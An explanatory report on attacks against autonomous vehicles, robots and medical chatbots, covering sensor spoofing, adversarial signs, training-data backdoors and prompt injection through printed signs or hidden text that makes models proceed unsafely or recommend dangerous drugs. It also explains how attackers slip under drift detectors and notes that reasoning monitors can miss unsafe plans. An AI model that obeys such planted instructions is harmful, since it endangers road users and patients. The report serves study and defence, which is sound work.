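Satellite navigation signals come from about 20,000 km up and are so faint on arrival that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Most civil receivers also can't check who sent a signal. A crude counterfeit makes the receiver's calculated position jump. In a carry-off attack, the counterfeit gradually overpowers the real signals and then shifts the calculated position away from the true one without a visible break, according to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo, Mao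 and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers.

A car given a false position may try to exit in the wrong place or steer onto the shoulder as if it were a lane. In 2019 Regulus Cyber, a company that sells protection against spoofing, reported that counterfeit signals had made a Tesla Model 3 turn off a highway by itself. A driverless car is a harder target because it usually checks its position with other sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that an attacker can often control the false position only to within metres.

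### Interference with aircraft and ships

The clearest evidence of false signals outside the laboratory comes from aviation and shipping. The navigation equipment involved contains no trained model, but cars use satellite receivers that work on the same principle.

Nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden met satellite navigation interference between January and April 2025, according to a report that six European countries sent to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) reports that the interference affected more than 27 percent of the region's flights in April. The six countries blamed Russian transmitters. CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, writes in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) that civil aircraft are not direct targets and are affected mainly because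 they fly near conflict zones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists wrong positions, clock shifts and false terrain warnings among the effects of spoofing. A terrain-warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can set off a warning about a mountain that isn't there. Pilots can't safely ignore the warning, because it might be real, but a sudden climb could take them towards another aircraft. Such uncoordinated climbs have happened, according to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) by EASA and EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates Europe's air traffic.

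Published counts measure different things. The figure of 123,000 includes both jamming and spoofing. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, says EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times as frequent as reported, which would mean about 300,000 incidents. Reports of jamming may now fall even if jamming doesn't, because guidance published by EASA lets airlines leave out cases that had no effect on safety, though they should still report every spoofing event.

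EASA also uses the position-quality values that aircraft broadcast to estimate interference, and it treats a physically impossible speed between two reported positions as a possible sign of spoofing. On 25 November 2026, Ankara's airspace ranked first among the affected regions for the preceding week and month.

EASA and EUROCONTROL expect the interference to continue. They plan to contain the threat for at least three years, since manufacturers can't quickly refit every type of aircraft. In the meantime, crews need training and working ground beacons as a backup.

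The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation around the Strait of Hormuz in the 24 hours before its advisory of 11 March. They affected several hundred ships and other maritime assets. Only seven cargo ships passed through the strait in a day, compared with an average of about 138 vessels. False positions were probably a minor reason for the drop, because projectiles or explosions had damaged three ships within two days.

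One ship's false position can also mislead others. *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from a University of Texas laboratory, explains that ships broadcast their positions over the automatic identification system (AIS), so a spoofed ship shows up in the wrong place on other ships' charts. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* gives an estimate of roughly 1,100 affected ships, some of which appeared to be at airports or over a nuclear power plant. A crew would reject such a position at once, but an error of 50 metres near a sandbank is much harder to notice.

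BIMCO, a shipowners' association, describes a more targeted attack in *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026). Attackers broadcast false signals that show ships close to a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed. BIMCO tells crews to prioritize what they can see and what their radar shows.

These cases aren't evidence of attacks on driverless cars, which rely less on satellites. But one transmitter can mislead every receiver in range, so it could disrupt many cars at once in a fleet that depended heavily on satellite positioning.

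### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. The light takes about 133 billionths of a second to reach an object 20 metres away and return. Many such echoes form a three-dimensional cloud of points. The receiver registers any suitable light that arrives at a plausible time, regardless of its source. An attacker's laser can therefore add points that look like a car or overwrite the echoes from a real one.

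The most realistic lidar test is probably the one by Sato and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*. They removed objects from the lidar data of a car driving at 60 km/h, succeeding at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. They could attack from as far as 110 metres. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if an obstacle reappears any closer than that.

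Driverless cars also use lidar to find their own position, by matching the points it measures to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack on this matching. In experiments with ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular algorithms. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues extended the attack to streets and buildings with many distinctive shapes, where earlier versions often failed. They also tested a defence that compares the lidar position with the vehicle's movement as estimated from its motion sensors, which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect.

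Attackers can deceive lidar without a laser of their own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the sensor's beams, which created phantom obstacles and hid real objects.

Lidar spoofing is hardest close to the car, because a real object there would return a dense set of points. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, so fake signals are less likely to match it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that avoids the distance limit by placing a phantom car farther away. The phantom car can move as if it were about to cut in, and the real car may brake because its software predicts a conflict.

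### Radar

Radar measures distance from radio echoes and speed from the shift in their frequency. It works in fog and darkness but gives only a coarse picture, so a fake echo needs little detail to look like a vehicle. Many cars use radar for automatic emergency braking, so a fake echo can make a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Strong radio noise can also jam the receiver and hide real vehicles.

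The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes field tests in which researchers spoofed the radar of a Lincoln MKZ equipped for automated driving. The five test scenarios included emergency braking, a lane change and cruise control. Tests on a complete vehicle are stronger evidence than a bench test, but these covered only one research car. A radar is harder to imitate if it randomly varies the signal it transmits.

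### Cameras

A camera records light and colour, and software has to infer distance from the picture, so a flat image of a person can pass for a real person. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected a human figure onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, which slowed from 18 to 14 mph. The reaction was mild, and Tesla has changed its software many times since.

Researchers have attacked cameras with infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras record. They have also used sound waves to disturb a camera's stabiliser, which blurs the image. A strong light can blind a camera, much as a low sun does. These attacks are harder against a moving car, because its distance and viewing angle keep changing.

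The same weakness can matter without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) deals with protecting driver-assistance cameras from the flashing lights of emergency vehicles.

### How sensors check each other

Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. A common method gives more weight to the more precise sensor. If two sensors have independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, the best combined estimate of their readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

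(*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the typical error is 1 metre for satellite positioning and 0.1 metres for lidar. The satellite reading then gets about 1 percent of the weight, and a fake reading that is 5 metres off moves the combined position by only 5 centimetres. But on a road with few landmarks, the lidar error might grow to 3 metres. The satellite reading then gets 90 percent of the weight, and the same fake reading moves the combined position by 4.5 metres.

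Shen and colleagues exploited such moments in *Drift with Devil* (2020). They simulated satellite spoofing on recordings of six real drives. In at least 97 percent of attempts, the resulting position error would have been large enough to take a car off the road.

Averaging can hide a disagreement that would have revealed the attack. In the example, the satellite and lidar positions could be 5 metres apart, which a separate check would detect. Disagreement is useful evidence because deceiving one kind of sensor is much easier than deceiving several in a consistent way. An obstacle that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera image is suspicious, and so is a satellite position that moves while the wheels are still.

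When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is false. A third measurement can help only if it is independent. EASA warns that spoofing can shift an aircraft's combined satellite and inertial position. If the satellite receiver continuously corrects the inertial system, one false signal can corrupt both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent protections.

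### Catching a slow drift

A carry-off attack can be so gradual that the sensor readings never differ much at any one moment. Suppose a car compares the distance it covers each second according to the satellites with the distance its wheels measure, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.5 metres. If the attacker adds 0.2 metres to the satellite distance each second, the alarm will never go off, although the position will be 60 metres wrong after five minutes.

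A running sum detects the drift by adding up the small differences. Each second, the software calculates

*S* = max(0, *S* + 0.2 − 0.1),

where 0.2 is the measured difference and 0.1 is an allowance for ordinary error. The "max" keeps *S* from falling below zero, so a long period of small differences can't offset a later attack. *S* starts at zero and grows by 0.1 metres a second. An alarm set to fire above 1 metre goes off after 11 seconds, when the position is 2.2 metres wrong. A second sum with the sign reversed catches drift in the other direction. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and it suits other slowly falsified readings too, such as the level of a factory tank.

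The settings involve a trade between delay and false alarms.

| Allowance per second | Alarm threshold | Alarm after | Position error by then | Single honest error that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 6 s | 1.2 m | Above 0.6 m |
| 0.1 m | 1 m | 11 s | 2.2 m | Above 1.1 m |
| 0.1 m | 2 m | 21 s | 4.2 m | Above 2.1 m |
| 0.15 m | 1 m | 21 s | 4.2 m | Above 1.15 m |
| 0.2 m | 1 m | Never | Keeps growing | Above 1.2 m |

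A lower threshold gives a faster alarm, but a single spinning wheel may set it off. Steady errors are worse. If new tyres are 1 percent larger than the software assumes, the wheel measurement falls short by 0.25 metres each second at 90 km/h. With the original settings, the alarm then goes off after seven seconds even though nobody has attacked the car. Raising the allowance to 0.3 metres prevents this, but the alarm then misses the attack as well. The car could correct its tyre size using satellite data, but an attacker who starts slowly enough could corrupt the correction.

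An attacker who knows the allowance can also stay within it. If the attacker shifts the position by 0.1 metres a second, *S* never rises, and the position is 30 metres wrong after five minutes. The detector limits how fast the attacker can move the position but not how far, so the car still needs an occasional check against something fixed, such as a mapped landmark.

Distance measured from the wheels is also a poor check on sideways drift. If a car moves 20 metres forward in a second and its false position slides 0.2 metres to the side, its apparent distance travelled changes by only about a millimetre. Detecting the drift requires a check on direction, for example from a gyroscope or the lane markings.

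*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) also compares satellite and onboard motion, but uses a trained model to judge how the difference develops. On two of three sets of real driving data, the detector achieved F1 scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. These are good results, but F1 doesn't measure how far a car drifts before the alarm.

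An attacker can evade such comparisons by keeping the false satellite track consistent with the car's real motion and the road network, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). The paper recommends also checking whether the camera shows the manoeuvre that the track implies, such as a turn.

### When two sensors report the same phantom

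Checking sensors against each other fails if an attacker deceives them all in a consistent way. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated such an attack on a camera and a lidar. They altered 400 recorded road scenes by inserting a picture of a car or pedestrian and a matching cluster of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. A trained object detector accepted the phantom as real in 342 scenes (85.5 percent), with rates of 88 percent for cars and 83 percent for pedestrians.

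The detector had to report the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence score above 0.5. Accepted cars scored 0.75 on average, but the median for accepted pedestrians was 0.56. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would have rejected about half of those pedestrians.

Khan and Hasan acknowledge that they built no attack hardware. On a road, an attacker would have to deceive both sensors within tens of milliseconds of each other and keep the two false objects aligned as the car moved. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between lidar scans a tenth of a second apart. The simulation also covered only detection, so it can't establish whether the phantom would last long enough to make a car brake.

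The success rate is hard to interpret. The phantoms came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, which a good detector should recognise, and some of the 58 misses may reflect the detector's ordinary error rate. Khan and Hasan also didn't test the camera image and the lidar points separately. The detector might have accepted the lidar points without the camera image, so the result doesn't show that deceiving both sensors works better than deceiving one.

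The simulation supports the more limited claim that a detector can accept fake data when its two sources agree. Radar could provide a further check, as could software that tests whether the supposed object blocks the lidar's view of what is behind it.

### Tests on complete vehicles and on components

A false reading has to pass through several stages of software before it affects the brakes or steering. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated one possible route by relabelling a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second in recorded driving data. The tracking software discarded the car's history, and the prediction of its path disappeared. In Tempe, Uber's software lost a pedestrian's history in much the same way, without an attacker.

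The table separates the attacks that researchers have tried on vehicles from those they have tested only on recorded data.

| Attack | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite spoofing | Tesla Model 3 | The car turned off a highway |
| Satellite spoofing against sensor fusion | Recorded drives | At least 97 percent success |
| Removing objects from lidar data | Car at 60 km/h | At least 96 percent success |
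| Spoofing lidar positioning | Ground vehicles | Position errors above 4.2 m |
| Radar spoofing | Lincoln MKZ | Feasible in five scenarios |
| Projecting a pedestrian | Tesla Model X | The car slowed by 4 mph |
| Changing an object's label | Recorded drive | The software lost track of a car |
| Coordinated camera and lidar phantom | Recorded scenes | 85.5 percent success |

Few studies test attacks on real vehicles. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that most evaluated attacks on datasets or in simulation. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Sixteen of the 48 studies also proposed defences that use several sensors, often without evidence that they would stop the attack in question.

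Component tests can overstate the danger because many experiments use simplified versions of real driving software. In one physical test, objects placed around a parked car misled the lidar software, and the resulting false prediction caused unnecessary hard braking. But Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, wouldn't predict a path for a stationary car, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Component tests can also understate the danger, because an attacker can pick scenes where the attack succeeds more often than average.

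## Inputs made to mislead a trained model

An adversarial example, such as a stop sign with misleading stickers, causes the trained model to misclassify what the sensor has correctly captured. A second sensor such as radar helps less here than against a phantom obstacle, because radar can't detect what is printed on a sign.

### How tiny changes add up

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

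maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no element of δ larger than ε.

A small ε keeps the change inconspicuous.

A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

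Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on a deliberate change that is no easier to see than the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that small changes to an input can mislead many neural networks because the networks respond almost linearly to such changes, even though they aren't linear overall. An attacker who has the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Without the model, the attacker can design the change on a similar one and hope that it also misleads the target.

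On a road, distance and glare would wipe out such faint changes. Attackers therefore use visible stickers or posters, which can make large changes confined to part of the picture. They optimise the pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The research model they targeted read it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the method among the classical physical attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system.

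The best evidence on whether such attacks work on cars in general comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, which they did not identify individually. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign.

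The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software. It designed each one on two publicly available models, which made 30 combinations, and drove past each altered sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars never failed to do so with unaltered signs.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, from the original papers | Successful combinations on the commercial cars |
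|---|---|---|
| RP2, the 2018 sticker method | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful attacks kept the same car from detecting the stop sign on all three drives. The attack with the highest published success rate failed on every car, so a high success rate on research models is a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a product.

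With only three drives per combination, an attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail all three in about one test out of 20. The overall result is more reliable because so many combinations failed. Wang and colleagues estimate that this result applies to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023, but their estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only four models.

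### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues investigated why the success rate was low. They showed each stationary car a normal sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars had stored the sign and its position, and deleted them only after passing the spot.

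If a car remembers a sign after one correct detection, an attack meant to hide the sign has to work the whole time the sign is in view. Suppose the sign is in view for *m* periods, each long enough for a detection, and the attack works in each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The sign stays hidden with probability *p*^*m*. An attack meant to make the car see a sign that isn't there needs only one false detection, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

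| Success in each of five periods | Hiding a real sign | Creating a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | More than 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | More than 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to success rates they measured on six research models that the attacks had not been designed for. The average success rate for hiding a stop sign fell from 39 to 13 percent. The average for creating a fake stop sign with the SIB method came to 64 percent.

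Memory is only part of the explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The formula also treats success in one period as independent of success in the next, but an attack that suits a particular model may work in every period. The cars' own models probably differ from the research models in ways that matter as much as memory, but the manufacturers don't publish their models.

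The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed, but less than four at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign in 80 percent of one-second periods has less than a 1 percent chance of hiding it throughout the approach at 5 mph, but about a 44 percent chance at 30 mph. The low test speed may therefore have made the cars with memory look safer than they are on a road.

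### Fake signs

If faking a sign is easier than hiding a real one, attackers should switch to fakes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like advertising or street art but that sign-recognition software mistakes for traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study.

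They drove two commercial cars past such pictures, ten times for each sign position. One car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h, the other a warning about children crossing, and the overall success rate was 97 percent. The cars only displayed the signs. The team tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a car stopped for a fake stop sign in all ten runs. A real car that obeyed a false limit of 5 km/h on a motorway could brake in front of fast traffic.

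The pictures were only moderately inconspicuous. When Ma and colleagues showed them to volunteers, 21 percent thought the pictures contained a real sign, and 41 percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before it is installed by adding altered examples to its training data, which is called a poisoning attack. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the example of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them, which the attacker labels as speed limit 100 signs. The model learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly but to report a speed limit whenever it sees the note. The note is a hidden trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor.

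Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger. Checking the training data by hand can also miss the poisoned images. If 100 of 100,000 training images are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains at least one of them about 39 percent of the time. The person checking must then recognise it as sabotage rather than an accidental labelling error, and Berghoff and colleagues note that such errors affect up to 30 percent of the labels in some data sets.

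A carmaker that collects and labels its own data is harder to attack this way than one that uses outside data. Many developers also start from a model someone else trained, which may already contain a backdoor.

Attackers can use more kinds of trigger against driving models that process language. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments with graffiti and mixed languages as triggers in a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The experiments measure how often the trigger works, how often the model reacts without it, and how well the model still answers ordinary questions. The last measurement matters because a backdoor that made ordinary answers worse would be noticed.

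### Text that a vehicle or robot obeys

Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, such as "stop". Developers hope such models will handle unusual situations better because they have learned from far more than driving data. But a model that can use the words on a road sign may also follow words an attacker has put there. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly follows instructions hidden in material it processes.

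Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed printed signs that do this. Their software searched for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene. They tested the signs on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. The no-attack column shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer when there was no attack.

| Test | Model | Without attack | With attack |
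|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

In the robot test, another vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but still output a command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read text could make this attack more effective unless developers also teach it which text to ignore.

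The attack also worked in a moving simulation. A drone that had always chosen a clear rooftop for an emergency landing chose a debris-covered one in 92 percent of runs when that rooftop had a sign marking it as safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving model, so bystanders may not understand the signs used in an attack.

Simple signs often failed, and Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model. Both models date from 2024, and neither was trained specifically for driving. The researchers did not test a commercial car, so the figures don't show how often such a sign would fool one.

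The memory that protects a car against a hidden sign can also preserve an attacker's false label. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that fetches objects. They placed stickers bearing the name of the requested object around the home. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, kept it after the sticker was out of view and sometimes delivered the wrong object.

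The attack succeeded in 67.8 percent of 59 trials. These were the only trials out of 1,199 in which Iranmanesh and Liu could clearly attribute any failure to the stickers, since the robot often failed without them. They had also replaced part of its vision software because the original did not respond to text. The result is evidence about a type of design rather than household robots on sale. The weakness is common in that type, though. The paper cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading handwritten text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

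Garbled text can mislead a driving model even if it contains no malicious instruction. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) altered the written commands given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, as a faulty speech-to-text system might. In simulation, this pushed the car measurably further from its reference path in up to 72 percent of cases. The attack requires access to the command channel, so it couldn't be carried out with a roadside sign. Simple filtering of the text helped considerably.

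Alpamayo also writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. A monitor that checked the written reasoning could therefore approve a dangerous path.

### Training against attacks and proving robustness

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for the most damaging small change to each example and adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average of

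max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε.

In the linear example, an attacker can shift the score by at most ε times the total size of the weights. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights and makes the classifier rely less on many weak clues. Those clues may be useful in ordinary pictures, which helps explain why this training often lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking.

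Training a model against faint changes to its inputs protects it only partly. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74 percent accuracy under strong attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, when each colour value could change by up to about 3 percent of its range. Ordinary models classify nearly all of the unaltered pictures correctly. Training against faint changes also gives no assurance against a large sticker or a misleading sentence.

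Any such test shows only that the attacks tried have failed. Berghoff and colleagues warned in 2020 that attackers who adapt to a defence may get around any single defence published by then. A certificate is stronger because it is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

The absolute values of the linear classifier's 1,000 weights sum to 100, so changing each input value by at most ε can move the score by at most 100ε. This proves that an image with a score of 0.6 keeps its label as long as ε is below 0.006.

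Large neural networks are too complicated for that, but a method called randomised smoothing gets around the problem. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. If at least a share *p* of the noisy copies would get that answer, with *p* above one half, no change of total size below

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. Since the software estimates *p* from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

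In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this method to certify correct answers for 71 percent of ImageNet test images, for any total change up to 0.5. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

A sticker can change an image by far more than that limit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A sticker that covers 5 percent of them and changes each by 0.5 produces a total change of about 43, or 87 times the certified limit. Other methods certify against patches directly. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal reported in 2022 that *PatchCleanser* could guarantee the right answer on 62 percent of ImageNet images against any square patch covering 2 percent of the picture.

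Even a certificate for patches covers only the labelled images and the kind of change it describes. It doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise the next sign, or that the car will brake correctly after recognising it. A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer, which then stays wrong under every permitted change. Smoothing is also slow. Certifying one image can take thousands of classifications, and a car has to process many images a second.

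Filters that look for suspicious patches have a more immediate drawback, because they can also block the detection of genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tested one that cut their fake signs' success rate to 44 percent, but it also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4 percent. Another preserved 97 percent of genuine detections but left the attack with an 83 percent success rate.

### How much the attacks matter on real roads

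Sceptics can point to the 28 of the 30 combinations that failed on commercial cars. Many other tests differ greatly from road conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a physical test with signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. Khan, Islam and Hasan found in their review that most studies of attacks on vehicle perception use recorded data or simulation.

Attacks also tend to weaken when an attacker has to print them. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printable patches disrupted software that plans a car's path from camera images less than direct digital changes did. The patches barely changed one planner's results. For another, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent on one recorded drive, a serious increase in the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. The patches never sent a car off the road or the wrong way.

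Sceptics also note that few malicious attacks on roads have been confirmed. The sign, patch and text attacks described here were all research demonstrations. Someone who wants to cause a crash has easier methods, such as removing a stop sign, which misleads human drivers too.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack may leave little trace once the attacker has removed the sign. If investigators recognised only one attack in 20, there would be a 5 percent chance that they confirmed none of 58 attacks. If they recognised half, the chance of confirming none would be about the same after only four attacks. The lack of cases is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks but provides little evidence about rare ones, and nobody knows what share of attacks investigators would recognise.

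Past failed attacks are also a limited guide because attackers can change their methods. Wang and colleagues found that hiding signs seldom worked and that faking them should be easier. A year later, Ma and colleagues reported 97 percent success with fakes. The 6.67 percent success rate for hiding signs applies to older attacks of one kind, so it isn't a general measure of how well commercial cars resist attack. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure progress, because the studies used different cars and signs.

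The harm depends on how the car uses the sign. If it only displays signs to the driver, an attentive driver can ignore a false one. A driverless car has nobody to correct it, but its map may contain permanent stop signs and speed limits, which the software can compare with what the camera detects. The map is less useful for checking a temporary speed limit at roadworks, because a genuine new sign would be missing from it too.

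## Telemedicine and remote care

A doctor treating a patient in another city often has only the data sent by a device or program, and a false reading can look as plausible as a true one. This makes errors harder to check than in driving, where a driver who doubts the speed limit on the dashboard can look at the road.

Remote care includes video consultations, online prescribing, home monitoring and, rarely, robotic surgery. A device sends the patient's information over a network to a clinician, often through a trained model, and the clinician sends back a treatment decision.

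| Link | Ordinary fault | Attack | What someone at the bedside could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Forgets to mention a new medicine | Lies to obtain a drug | Examine the patient, look at the medicine boxes |
| Device | A glucose sensor reads too low | An intruder changes the readings | Measure again with another instrument |
| Network | The connection drops | Someone alters a message on the way | Treat the patient without the connection |
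| Model | Overlooks a drug interaction | Follows instructions hidden in its input | Take the history again |
| Clinician | Approves a summary without reading it | Receives a falsified summary | Question the patient directly |

### What distance removes

A doctor in the same room may notice swollen ankles or slurred speech without planning to look for either. In a letter about automated prescription renewals in Utah, the American College of Physicians called routine renewal requests an important opportunity to identify a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine.

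Remote clinicians also lose the ability to check a reading independently. A nurse at the bedside who distrusts a monitor can take a pulse by hand, but a remote clinician may receive the pulse, the oxygen level and the patient's own account through a single app. If that app is compromised, a second sensor connected to it adds little protection.

In remote care, there may be nobody with the patient to intervene. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar can't answer a call from the clinic, even if the clinic notices the alarm right away.

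These security problems don't make remote care worse than the alternative, which for many patients is no care. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal service, blames patients' failure to take their medicines for 125,000 preventable US deaths a year. It attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but the company counts unaffordable medicines as friction, and automated renewal doesn't make them cheaper.

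### Medical chatbots under attack

Prompt injection, which made a driving model obey a printed sign, also works on chatbots that give medical advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations, half of them under attack. The conversations used 12 clinical scenarios and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

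Each conversation had six turns. In the third, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. Some additions used the patient's details to make a bad recommendation seem natural, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4 percent). Without an attack, the models made unsafe recommendations in four of 108 conversations. In 69.4 percent of the attacked conversations, the bad advice remained in the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

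The overall figure combines attacks that could cause very different degrees of harm. In five of the 12 scenarios, the attacker only wanted the model to recommend red ginseng, and all 45 of those attacks worked. In another scenario, the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times, but the other two models never refused.

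Lee and colleagues then tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on larger models. It succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since an attack that works only 55 percent of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in 20.

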